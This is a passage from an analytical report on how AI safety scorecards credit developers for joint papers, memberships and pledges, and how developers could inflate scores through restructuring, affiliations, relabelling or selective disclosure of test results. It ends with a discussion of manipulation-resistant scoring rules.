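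The number of developers that deserve credit depends on the rule:

- Fractional counting by author gives developers nothing. Ten of the paper's 12 authors worked at Active Site, the laboratory that ran the trial, one worked at METR, and one was independent.
- A rule based on whose models took part credits Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.
- A rule based on who helped would credit six companies, because the paper also thanks staff at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with its design and operations.

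The Institute's indicator measures whether companies conduct such trials. None of the developers conducted this one, so strictly it should not count as any company's own trial. It would still be fair to record it under all three companies whose models were used, with a note that an outside laboratory ran it. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. If a developer switched these off for the researchers, it deserves some credit for giving them access.

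The result also belongs jointly to all three companies. Participants could switch freely between models, so the trial cannot show how much Gemini alone helped. A reader who saw the result only in Google DeepMind's record might think it measured Gemini's effect alone.

Whether a developer should also get credit as a member of the Frontier Model Forum is a separate question. The paper names the funders but not the amount each gave, so the Forum's grant can't yet be divided among its members.

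Double counting can also happen when an organisation changes its name. Active Site used to be called Panoplia Laboratories, as METR (2026) notes, and the Index uses the old name. If another company's survey answer mentioned a trial by Active Site, a reviewer might mistake it for a second study. The publisher could prevent this by giving each study one entry, with its title, its date and the current and former names of the organisations involved, and linking every company's record to that entry.

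### One piece of work under several indicators

A single developer can also receive credit for the same work more than once. For example, the Institute lists OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project under two indicators, existential safety strategy and support for outside research. Together, those indicators would make up 1/12 of OpenAI's overall score if reviewers weighted indicators equally. The Institute lists Google DeepMind's own research fund, which it says distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, only under support for outside research.

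The grant belongs under support for outside research. The strategy indicator is meant to assess a company's plans for keeping very powerful AI under control, and funding other people to study the problem barely counts as such a plan. A reviewer who has already credited the money elsewhere should probably ignore it when scoring strategy.

Repetition is more reasonable for external tests. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Opus 4.7's hacking abilities and Irregular's test of GPT-5.5 each appear under two indicators, one for dangerous capabilities and one for testing before release. The first covers what the developer tested for and what it found, while the second covers who did the testing and how independent they were. A developer could do well on one and badly on the other, for example by running excellent tests without outsiders.

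Meta's record shows how the same work can count in two domains. The Institute found no mentoring programme or research grants at Meta, so the only support for outside research it lists is the early access Meta gave external testers of Muse Spark. That access already counts in the risk assessment domain, under testing before release. With equal weights, the two indicators make up 1/36 and 1/24 of the overall score, or about 7% together.

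This kind of repetition is harder for reviewers to notice because the Institute assigns them domains by expertise. A reviewer who grades only existential safety may not know that another reviewer has already credited Meta's testers under risk assessment.

A publisher could assign each piece of evidence to a main indicator and count it under another only if it shows something different there. The evidence sheets should list every indicator under which it appears. Reviewers would then see that OpenAI's £5.6 million grant counts as funding and that the strategy indicator needs other evidence. They would also have to decide whether the access Meta gave its testers helped anyone do research beyond the tests Meta wanted before release.

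## Should memberships and pledges earn points?

A joint paper at least contains work that a scorecard's publisher can divide among the contributors. Scorecards have also awarded points when a developer joins an industry body or signs a pledge, even though outsiders may see no work in either case.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper scored AI companies directly, so evidence from other industries isn't needed here. But its evidence stops at the end of 2024, so the scores aren't a guide to how the companies behave today.

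### The White House commitments and the scores

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to red-team their models, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and watermark AI-generated images and audio. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company passed an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Press reports and leaks did not count. The score is the percentage of indicators passed. OpenAI passed 25 and scored 83.3%.

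| Company | Frontier Model Forum member | Score | Passes on indicators that did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 83.3% | 0 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80.0% | 4 |
| Google | Yes | 76.7% | 0 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73.3% | 0 |
| Amazon | Yes | 66.7% | 1 |
| Meta | Yes | 66.7% | 0 |
| IBM | No | 53.3% | 4 |
| Nvidia | No | 50.0% | 4 |
| Salesforce | No | 50.0% | 4 |
| Palantir | No | 46.7% | 7 |
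| Cohere | No | 43.3% | 4 |
| Scale AI | No | 40.0% | 4 |
| Adobe | No | 36.7% | 0 |
| Inflection | No | 36.7% | 4 |
| Stability AI | No | 36.7% | 0 |
| Apple | No | 13.3% | 0 |

The final version of the paper, published in October 2025, has some inconsistent figures. The average score is 54% in the abstract but 53.3% in the results section. The text also lists Palantir and Scale AI at 36.7% each. The scores in the table come from the indicator-by-indicator results in the longer version, and they average 53.3%.

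### How membership became a pass

All 16 companies passed one indicator by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government standards agency had set up. The companies had promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, so joining the consortium kept that promise. But because every company passed, the indicator doesn't distinguish between them. It was also one of only four indicators that Apple passed.

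A related indicator measured whether the forum shares sensitive information about risks. Wang and colleagues did not accept the consortium because they found no evidence that its members exchanged such information there. Seven companies passed, six of them as members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that also helped fund the biology trial. The seventh was Stability AI, which had made commitments about sharing information on child sexual abuse material.

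The same six companies also passed on sharing information with other companies, because they are members of the Forum. IBM and Salesforce passed because they belong to the AI Alliance. Scale AI passes in the results table but not in the written reasons.

To pass, a company was supposed to share non-public information about risks or safeguards. For the Forum's members, Wang and colleagues cited only the fact that the Forum makes such sharing possible, and named nothing that a member had shared. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members did not sign their formal agreement to exchange information until March 2025, three months after the study's cut-off. They may have shared information informally before then, but Wang and colleagues assumed this without showing it.

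Inflection got stricter treatment on the indicator for safety research. It belonged to a safety working group at MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, but failed the indicator because it showed no evidence of its own contributions. If the Forum's members had failed the same test on both information-sharing indicators, each would have lost two passes, or 6.7 percentage points.

Companies also earned passes by taking part in shared events. Eight companies passed the indicator for external red teaming, and for four of them (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) the only evidence was their participation in the same public exercise, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

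Meta passed the child-protection indicator because it partners with two charities, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Wang and colleagues' definition of protecting children included such partnerships. They noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined the same goal. Adobe got the same point on more direct evidence, since it uses tools that detect and block known abuse images.

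All 16 companies had joined the consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator for sharing information with the government. Each had an agreement that let the US AI Safety Institute test its models, which showed that the company gave the government something the public didn't have.

### Passes for indicators that did not apply

Eight companies passed all four watermarking indicators because their main models did not produce audio or images, and Amazon passed one for the same reason. These automatic passes account for 33 of the 59 watermarking passes. Watermarking had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92.2%. It would still have ranked first without the automatic passes, because companies whose main models did produce audio or images averaged about 84%.

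Palantir, a data-analysis company, also passed all three indicators on protecting model weights, because Wang and colleagues did not believe it developed frontier models. This gave it the only perfect score for weight security, a commitment on which even OpenAI passed just two indicators. The paper therefore gives two averages for weight security, 22.9% with Palantir's automatic passes and about 17% without them.

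Automatic passes can put companies in the wrong order. Adobe, which had built tools for labelling images and checking their origin, scored 36.7%. Palantir scored 46.7%, but half of its 14 passes came from indicators that did not apply to it.

Failing the companies instead would be no fairer, because Anthropic would lose 13.3 points for not making an image generator. It would be better to leave the indicator out of the total for any company it doesn't apply to. Palantir would then have 7 passes out of 23, or 30.4%, and fall below Adobe. Each remaining indicator would count for slightly more, which seems a minor drawback.

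A publisher should look at all of a company's models before deciding that an indicator doesn't apply. Wang and colleagues based the automatic passes for watermarking on each company's flagship model, so a company could pass automatically even if another of its models produced images.

### Why Forum members scored higher

The Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Recalculating the averages from the individual scores shows how much of that gap came from membership itself.

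| Indicators counted | Forum members | Other companies | Gap in points, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 74.4% | 40.7% | 34 |
| Without the two that Forum membership earned | 72.6% | 42.1% | 30 |
| Without those that did not apply | 73.7% | 34.0% | 40 |
| Without either | 71.8% | 35.2% | 37 |

Membership points therefore explain only about a tenth of the gap. Automatic passes narrowed the gap by more than membership points widened it, because companies outside the Forum received 31 of the 36 passes.

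Better safety practice plausibly explains much of the rest. All six members passed the indicator for internal red teaming, which a company could not pass just by being a member, and Nvidia was the only other company to pass. But Salesforce had reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and failed because it did not show that they covered the required risks, so the members may have passed partly because they documented their work better. The Forum publishes technical reports intended in part to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so joining could have improved the members' practices, their documentation or both.

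The effect of signing early is hard to separate from that of membership. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%, but six of the first seven belonged to the Forum. The exception, Inflection, scored 36.7%, which suggests that signing early wasn't enough for a high score, though one company isn't conclusive evidence. Both groups also had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off.

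Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of company size. A large company can more easily afford staff to run programmes and write about them, but size alone does not explain the results well. Apple came last, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off, and Nvidia scored 50%. Anthropic and OpenAI, both much smaller, had the two highest scores.

The type of business probably matters more. The July 2023 commitments named five existing models as examples of the industry's frontier, all made by companies that belong to the Forum. Unsurprisingly, promises written with those models in mind suited their makers better than they suited Adobe or Salesforce.

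A before-and-after comparison would better test the effect of membership. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, so scores from early 2024 and a year later could have shown whether their practices changed, but the study scored each company only once.

### Pledges in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute counts five pledges and other voluntary acts among the ten indicators in its information-sharing domain.

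| Indicator | What it asks of a company | Position in the Summer 2026 Index |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Publish answers to a detailed safety questionnaire | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so |
| EU Code of Practice | Sign the code | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI signed; xAI signed one chapter; Meta declined |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sign, and publish a safety framework | Seven signed; Mistral and Z.ai had published no framework |
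| AI Safety Index survey | Answer the Institute's questions | Five answered |
| October 2025 superintelligence statement | Endorse a ban on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and has public support | Only Z.ai's chief executive signed for a company's leadership |

If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, these five would make up 1/12 of the overall score and could move it by up to 4.3/12, or about 0.36 points. That is slightly more than the usual gap between letter grades.

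The five measure quite different things. A company that answers the G7 questionnaire has published information that others can check. Endorsing the superintelligence statement expresses an opinion, which may be sincere and important but doesn't show what a company does with its own models.

The Seoul commitments show the problem with giving points for signing a pledge. Mistral and Z.ai signed but published no safety framework. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek neither signed nor published one. A point for signing would put Mistral and Z.ai ahead for a promise they had not kept, but putting them behind would discourage companies from signing. It is fairer to give all four no points and to note the unkept promise beside Mistral's and Z.ai's scores.

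For companies that did publish a framework, a point for signing is largely double counting. The Index already grades the frameworks in a separate domain, where a reader can learn much more about them.

A company can also weaken a pledge after earning credit for it. According to the Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. A publisher that credits pledges has to check their current wording for every edition.

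### Is joining enough?

The case for giving points is that joining is a real step that is easy to verify. Anyone can look up a member list, whereas two reviewers may disagree about whether a company "advances safety research". Pledges can also come sooner than laws. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people called voluntary commitments a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation.

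Membership may also be the only public sign of work that has to stay secret. A company that finds a way to get past a rival's safeguards should tell the rival, not the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols through a confidential system. A scorecard that ignored this would give companies no credit for sharing information responsibly.

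But the update does not show which members did the sharing. The Forum had the same six members in June 2026, according to testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). If one of them had reported 40 vulnerabilities and another had reported none but read all 40, both would get the same point for membership. The Future of Life Institute noted the lack of detail about individual companies, yet it used the same paragraph about the Forum as evidence for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

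Points for membership can also be unfair to companies that can't join. Wang and colleagues required a risk-sharing forum to restrict who could join, which makes sense for dangerous information. But a company the forum doesn't admit can't earn the point that way, even if it is willing to share.

The case against awarding points for membership is stronger for a safety scorecard. Wang and colleagues were checking whether companies had kept their promises, some of which were promises to join something. A safety scorecard has to measure what the company did after joining. It should therefore list membership without awarding points for it, and give points for the member's own contribution.

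### Evidence of a member's own contribution

The kind of evidence needed depends on what the organisation or pledge is for. The examples below are proposals, and no scorecard seems to have used them together.

| Membership or pledge | Evidence that would earn points |
|---|---|
| Standards consortium | Drafts, test data or staff time that the company supplied |
| Frontier Model Forum | Number and type of risks the company reported, and how soon after finding them |
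| Child-protection partnership | Safeguards added to the company's models, and abuse material detected and reported |
| Seoul commitments | A published framework, and release decisions made under it |

Sharing information with governments can leave a similar record. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might brief an agency about a new capability, an emerging threat or early red-teaming results. The developer could publish the briefing's date, agency and general subject without revealing how to carry out an attack, and the agency could confirm that the briefing took place.

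The Frontier Model Forum could publish a yearly count of the items each member shares in each category, since *FMF Information Sharing* already sorts the information into categories such as threats and "capabilities of concern". Where even a count would reveal too much, the Forum could name the members that had shared at least one item, which would be enough to distinguish them from members that only receive information.

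## How could a developer raise its score without doing more safety work?

A developer could earn points with little effort by joining a forum. It could also change which companies, papers, staff or test results a scorecard counts. Each method in the table depends on a particular rule about boundaries or credit, so a publisher can often block it by choosing a different rule.

| Route | Rule that opens it | Rule that closes or narrows it |
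|---|---|---|
| Move risky work to an affiliate | Score only the AI unit | Score everything under common control |
| Buy a safety organisation and claim its past work | Credit past work to the current owner | Credit whoever employed the researchers at the time |
| Add the developer's name to other people's papers | Full counting by listed affiliation | Fractional counting, for employees only |
| Relabel staff or contracts as safety | Let each company define "safety" | Use one definition, based on tasks |
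| Fund many small partnerships | Give a point for each partner | Count money or staff time |
| Disclose only favourable arrangements | Score whatever the developer volunteers | Require a full list and give no credit for gaps |

These routes follow from the scoring rules, and nobody seems to have studied them at AI developers. The closest evidence comes from companies that sold polluting factories, universities that climbed a research ranking, and a popular ranking of AI models.

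### Moving work outside the boundary

Suppose an AI unit has 100 staff, of whom 10 work on safety and 40 run a companion chatbot. The safety share is 10%. If the parent moves the 40 chatbot staff to a sister company, and the scorecard covers only the AI unit, the share becomes:

10 / (100 − 40) = 16.7%

Nobody has done any new safety work. The unit's record may also look cleaner, because future lawsuits over the chatbot will name the sister company.

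If the score covers all companies under common control, the share stays at 10%, because the sister company's 40 staff still count. But the parent could then sell 51% of the chatbot company and give up control, which would bring the share back to 16.7%. An equity-share boundary would still count 49% of the 40 staff after the sale, making the share 10 / 79.6, or about 12.6%.

Publishing the number of safety staff beside the percentage would help, because readers would see that the number was still 10. The AI Safety Index asks companies only for the number, so this trick would not work on it directly.

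Sales of polluting industrial plants show how much a company's rating can improve after a move like this. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 such sales in the United States between 2000 and 2020. They matched the sales to official records of each plant's toxic emissions, then compared how emissions changed at plants that were sold and plants that were not.

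Pollution at the sold plants did not fall relative to the other plants. It also did not fall across the sellers' and buyers' plants combined, so the sellers were not simply keeping the plants they could clean up. Yet the sellers' environmental ratings rose by 160% on average and their overall sustainability ratings by 103%. A seller's yearly chance of facing action from the US environmental regulator fell by about 5 percentage points, from an average of around 7%.

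The rating is the number of a company's environmental strengths minus the number of its weaknesses, so the average is close to zero and even a small rise is a large percentage, such as this 160%. In an earlier version of the paper, Duchin and colleagues put the average at 0.15 and the rise at about 0.22. That rise is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is still a real reward for a sale that left pollution unchanged.

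Many sellers also kept business ties to the plants they sold. The earlier version compared each buyer with five similar companies that might have bought the plant instead. Companies that already had a supply or joint-venture relationship with the seller were 34% more likely to be the buyer. Sellers were also more likely to start doing business with the buyer after the sale. In *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025), Xu called such sales a "cosmetic" redrawing of the company's boundary.

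An AI developer could similarly raise its score by selling a risky chatbot business to a partner while still supplying the model behind it. Duchin and colleagues recommend that sustainability raters also count pollution at a company's suppliers and partners. The closest equivalent for a scorecard is to keep judging the developer's own part in the chatbot after the sale, as with Google and Character.AI.

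The study is weaker evidence about motive. The researchers told ProMarket that they could not directly observe why companies sold. The sellers also saved money on fines and clean-up costs, so a better rating may have been a side effect. But ratings did not rise when companies sold assets that did not pollute, so the gains are unlikely to have come from selling assets in general.

### Buying a safety organisation's past

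A developer that buys a safety organisation gains its staff and could also claim credit for its past work. Suppose a developer has published 8 safety papers since 2023 and buys a laboratory that has published 12. If the scorecard credits past work to the current owner, the developer's total rises to 20 on the day of the purchase. Tallies that cover several years, like the one in the AI Safety Index, are especially vulnerable to this.

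Restating earlier scores after a merger would stop the 12 papers from looking like an improvement, but the developer would still have 20 papers in the latest edition. A better rule is to credit each paper to the organisation that employed its authors when they wrote it. The developer would then earn credit for the laboratory's work only if it was done under the developer's ownership.

Developers do buy companies that make safety tools. About a month after launching Frontier, its platform for companies' AI agents, OpenAI agreed to acquire Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security faults. Promptfoo had 23 staff, according to founders Webster and D'Angelo in *Promptfoo joining OpenAI*. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* put the firm's value at about $119 million.

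OpenAI gave a commercial reason for buying Promptfoo. It said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier because businesses need to test their AI agents and keep records for oversight. It also promised to continue the open-source version. None of this suggests that OpenAI wanted a better safety grade.

Raising a safety grade would also be a poor reason to spend that much. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, the Index's indicator for technical safety research could change a company's overall score by at most 4.3/24, or about 0.18 points. Promptfoo works mostly on products, so its work might not count as technical safety research.

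The purchase does affect who counts as an outside tester. A test by Promptfoo's staff could no longer count as independent evidence about OpenAI's models, and a rival whose model they tested would be relying on a competitor. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that more than 125,000 developers use the software. Someone who runs the open-source tool without OpenAI's involvement could still provide independent evidence, so a scorecard should judge the independence of the person who ran the test.

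### Adding a name to other people's papers

A developer could also offer part-time posts to university researchers who agree to list it on their papers. Suppose 20 researchers each publish two safety papers a year, all separate, and each paper has four authors. Under full counting, the developer gains 40 papers. Under fractional counting by author, each paper earns it half of one author's quarter share, because the researcher also lists a university:

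40 × (1/4) × (1/2) = 5 papers

Fractional counting therefore removes most of the gain. To remove the rest, a publisher could require evidence that the developer employed the researcher and that the work was part of the job.

Universities have gained from arrangements like this. Times Higher Education's *Secondary affiliations lift King Abdulaziz University in rankings* reported that 122 highly cited researchers listed the Saudi university as a secondary affiliation. Yves Gingras of the University of Quebec at Montreal, who provided the data, also found that 82% of the highly cited researchers linked to Saudi institutions listed them only as secondary affiliations abroad. South Africa had the next highest share, at 45%. Gingras cited a 2011 investigation by the journal *Science*, which found that some Saudi universities offered such researchers well-paid adjunct posts that required little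 time on site.

Counting only a researcher's main affiliation would not fully solve the problem, because some researchers have changed that too. *The affiliation game of Saudi Arabian higher education research institutions*, a report by the Barcelona consultancy SIRIS Academic, examined a yearly list of highly cited researchers published by Clarivate, a data company. A university's place in the Shanghai ranking depends partly on how many of these researchers it has. According to a summary by Library Learning Space (2023), the report found that dozens of them had named a Saudi university as their main affiliation instead of their main employer. Many were only guest researchers there.

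In 2022, 11 of the researchers with a Saudi main affiliation listed a Spanish institution second. Rafael Luque, a Spanish chemist, worked full-time for the University of Córdoba. In March 2023 the newspaper El País reported that he had been suspended without pay for 13 years over incorrect affiliations, according to SIRIS Academic's *The affiliation game between Spanish and Saudi Arabian higher education research institutions* (2023).

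The numbers fell soon after these reports. SIRIS Academic's *A turning point for Saudi Arabian affiliations* found that none of the researchers on the 2023 list combined a Saudi main affiliation with a Spanish secondary one. The German total fell from five to one. SIRIS expected the change to leave only one Saudi university in the Shanghai top 200. The timing suggests that publicity discouraged the practice, though SIRIS did not test this against other explanations.

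Some joint posts are real jobs. A professor who spends two days a week at an AI developer should be able to list both employers. A publisher could ask what share of working time goes to each employer and divide the credit accordingly.

### Relabelling staff and splitting grants

Relabelling may be the cheapest way to raise a score, because a company does not have to move or pay anyone. Suppose the unit of 100 people also has 15 engineers who keep its service running and block spam accounts. If managers rename this group "platform safety", the reported number of safety staff rises from 10 to 25. A developer could also relabel contracts, for example by reporting the $3 million a year it already pays for ordinary computer security as spending on AI safety.

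Neither a control boundary nor fractional counting would catch this, because the people and the money do belong to the developer. The publisher needs a written definition of safety work based on tasks, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or researching how to control them. It should also ask for a list of teams with a sentence on what each one does. When a company's total rises sharply, the publisher can ask how many people are new hires and how many have changed teams or titles.

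A new label can be accurate. Engineers who used to block spam may now spend their days stopping people from using a model to write malware, and keeping their old title would then be misleading. Under a task-based definition, they would count as safety staff from the date their work changed.

A developer could also raise its score by splitting the same funding among more partners. With $1 million for outside research, it could fund one team for two years or give 20 universities $50,000 each. If a scorecard gives a point for each partner, the second choice earns 20 times as many points. Both choices would score the same if the scorecard counted the money instead.

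A long list of logos could also impress a reviewer who has no fixed formula. The evidence sheet could prevent this by giving the number of grants, their total amount and the size of the largest.

A developer can have good reasons to spread money thinly, since small grants can pay for students' first projects or let a funder try several ideas before backing one. But if most of its partners received too little to pay a researcher for a few months, the scorecard should not describe the programme as large.

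### Publishing only the best result

A developer can raise its score by commissioning several tests and publishing only the best result. Suppose a model's true score on a safety test is 70, and results vary around that score with a standard deviation of 5. With 10 tests, the published score will average about 77.7, because the highest of 10 results lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

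The closest evidence from AI comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by popularity rather than safety. It shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many unreleased versions of a model there and keep the scores private. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models.

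To see how much luck could affect a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In either case, a developer that could hide the lower score would gain several places.

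Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the ranking, and began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared less often than others. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the gain in its simulation. One passage gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

The operator, now called Arena, disputed much of this. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It also pointed out that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped. It estimated that a developer testing 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

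*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) later estimated a higher gain of 32 to 56 points from picking the best of 27 versions, in simulations that drew on 4,676 Arena matches. Its estimate included variation from how an evaluation is set up, which Arena's did not, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Arena has a good argument about luck, because fresh votes will correct a score that was too high by chance. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. But the programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's reply skipped the most interesting point, that developers could hide all their lower scores. Willison thought this encouraged developers to game the ranking and hid useful information about how well they were doing.

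A developer may also submit a different version of its model for scoring than the one it releases to the public. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters, and Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Arena has since changed some of its rules. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* said that the score of a model tested before release stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score published before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers can still test several private versions, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a strict, public limit on private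 versions, such as three at a time.

The ranking is still open to other kinds of manipulation. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used public Arena data to test the effect of adding 10 copies of a carefully chosen model. Another model could rise by as many as 15 places, although 1 to 7 was more typical. The added model does not have to belong to the developer that benefits.

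Selective disclosure could do more lasting damage to a safety scorecard than to Arena. Arena collects new votes every day, but a scorecard may rely on a developer's one published test report for six months, with no new data to correct a lucky result. The scorecard's publisher could ask developers to register each outside test before it starts, then list every registered test and mark those without published results. Some tests for dangerous abilities have to stay confidential, but a developer can usually reveal that a test took place.

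The scorecard should also mark undisclosed contracts and partnerships as missing, as it would a tester's undisclosed terms.

### Has any AI developer restructured for a better grade?

There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer restructuring to improve a safety grade. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the AI Safety Index has existed only since 2024 and a company that restructured for this reason would be unlikely to announce it.

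The reorganisations at Alibaba and xAI have more obvious explanations than gaming the score, since a sale or merger can raise money, cut costs or bring together two teams that work on the same product. xAI's grade also fell after its sale. If a score rises after a reorganisation, the publisher should correct it but not accuse the company of gaming without better evidence, such as internal documents.

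Patterns across many companies can reveal more than a single case. Duchin and colleagues could compare polluting plants with other assets because they had data on hundreds of sales. A publisher that rates nine developers can do little of this kind of comparison.

Developers may also care too little about current scorecards to game them. Four of the nine companies did not answer the Index's survey, even though answering counted towards their score. One was xAI, which had taken part in the previous editions since the first, according to the Future of Life Institute. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, full marks for answering could add up to 4.3/60, or about 0.07 points. xAI scored 0.65, and a D- begins at 0.7. It may therefore have given up a passing grade by not answering, so it is hard to believe that it would reorganise a company to get one.

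However, the companies at the top of the table seem to care more, since all of the top five answered the 2026 survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five leading companies had also taken part in the previous edition, which the Institute presented as a first. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it intends the Index to create reputational pressure. Pressure strong enough to improve a company's behaviour could also tempt the company to improve only its score.

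How much a grade must matter before a developer tries to game it also depends on the method. Buying a company or selling a business costs millions and disrupts the staff, so a letter grade alone is unlikely to justify it. Renaming a team or leaving a bad test result out of a survey answer costs almost nothing. A publisher with limited time should therefore check definitions and missing results before it looks for suspicious mergers. It should look harder at mergers if regulators, insurers or large customers begin to use the grades, because a better grade could then be worth a substantial amount of money.

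## Which scoring rules are hardest to manipulate?

Splitting a grant or moving a team into another company raises a score only if the scoring formula gives extra points for it. Economists have worked out which formulas resist this, mostly in work on debts, credit scores and employees' pay. These results are mathematical, so they apply wherever their assumptions hold, but nobody seems to have tested them on AI scorecards.

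### Splitting and merging

Suppose a scorecard gives a company f(x) points for an amount x of safety work, and a corporate group's total is the sum of its companies' points. The group earns f(a + b) points if it keeps a + b units of work in one company, and f(a) + f(b) if it divides them between two. These totals should be equal because the amount of work is the same.

Under a rule with diminishing returns, each extra unit of work earns fewer points than the last. A group can then raise its total by splitting its work between two companies, because each company's first units earn the most. With increasing returns, later units earn more, so merging companies raises the total. The table compares four rules for a group with 100 safety staff.

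| Rule | One company of 100 | Two companies of 50 | The group gains by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root: 10√x | 100 | 141.4 | Splitting |
| Square: x²/100 | 100 | 50 | Merging |
| Threshold: 100 points for 60 or more staff | 100 | 0 | Merging |
| Proportional: x | 100 | 100 | Neither |

A threshold can also reward splitting. A group with 120 staff would earn 100 points as one company but 200 as two companies of 60. A rule that gives a point for each partner works the same way, with the smallest possible grant as the threshold.

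A rule is immune to both splitting and merging only if, for all amounts a and b:

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

If a and b are both zero, this becomes f(0) = 2f(0), so a company that does no work must earn no points. If both are 1, f(2) = 2f(1). Adding another unit gives f(3) = 3f(1), and so on for every whole number. Two half-units make one unit, so half a unit must earn half of f(1), and the same reasoning covers every other fraction. Any remaining number lies between fractions as close to it as we like, so if f never falls as work increases, that number must fit the pattern too. Such a rule must therefore be f(x) = cx, where c is the number of points for one unit.

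A linear scoring rule can still be manipulated. If every company got 5 points for existing and 1 point for each safety employee, a group would gain 5 points for each subsidiary it created.

A publisher can also block splitting by adding up the group's work before applying the formula. Under the square-root rule, the group would earn 10√(50 + 50) = 100 points however many companies it had. This is another reason to score everything under common control, although the method fails if the publisher misses a subsidiary.

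A group can manipulate an average of its companies' grades in a different way, by splitting up its best company. If a group has one laboratory with a grade of 4 and another with a grade of 0, its average is 2. Splitting the first laboratory into three companies, each with a grade of 4, would raise the average to 3. Weighting each company's grade by its size removes the gain.

### Theorems about dividing claims

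A similar problem arises when a bankrupt firm cannot repay all its creditors. *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill, 1982) introduced the formal version, in which a rule divides a fixed sum among people whose claims add up to more than that sum. Creditors might try to get more by splitting a claim among several invented creditors or by combining their claims.

*Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) gives an example in which three creditors claim 1, 3 and 3 from a firm that has 6 left. One well-known rule divides the money as equally as possible without paying anyone more than they claim, so the creditors receive 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone receives 2. The transfer raises the first two creditors' combined payment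 from 3.5 to 4. Under proportional division, they would receive about 3.43 between them with or without the transfer.

O'Neill proved that proportional division is the only rule for bankruptcies that prevents gains from splitting and merging and also meets four other conditions. The rule must pay out the whole sum, ignore creditors' names, respond smoothly to changes in claims, and pay the others the same amounts if a creditor with no claim leaves. Later papers showed that some of these conditions were unnecessary. Ju and colleagues reach the same conclusion when each claim is a single number, there are at least three potential claimants, and the rule covers every way of dividing the same total claim. They then need only three conditions:

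- The rule pays out exactly the sum available.
- Two claimants can't change their combined payment by merging, and one claimant can't do so by splitting in two.
- Payments meet a mild technical limit, which every rule without negative payments satisfies.

Equal sharing can be manipulated if the number of claimants can change. If three developers share 6 points equally, each gets 2, and moving work between them makes no difference. But if one developer splits into two companies, each of the four companies gets 1.5 points, so that developer's total rises to 3.

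The result also extends to several kinds of work. Suppose a publisher has 100 points to divide, 60 for testing and 40 for research. A developer with half the industry's testing and a quarter of its research would earn 30 + 10 = 40 points. The theorem requires proportional division within each kind of work, but it does not determine the 60/40 split between them.

These theorems fit a scorecard that reports each developer's share of the industry's safety work, because one developer's gain is then another's loss. They fit the AI Safety Index less well, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade each company against absolute standards instead of dividing a fixed number of points. The derivation of f(x) = cx does not need a fixed total, so it is more useful for scorecards like the Index.

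### The limits of proportional points

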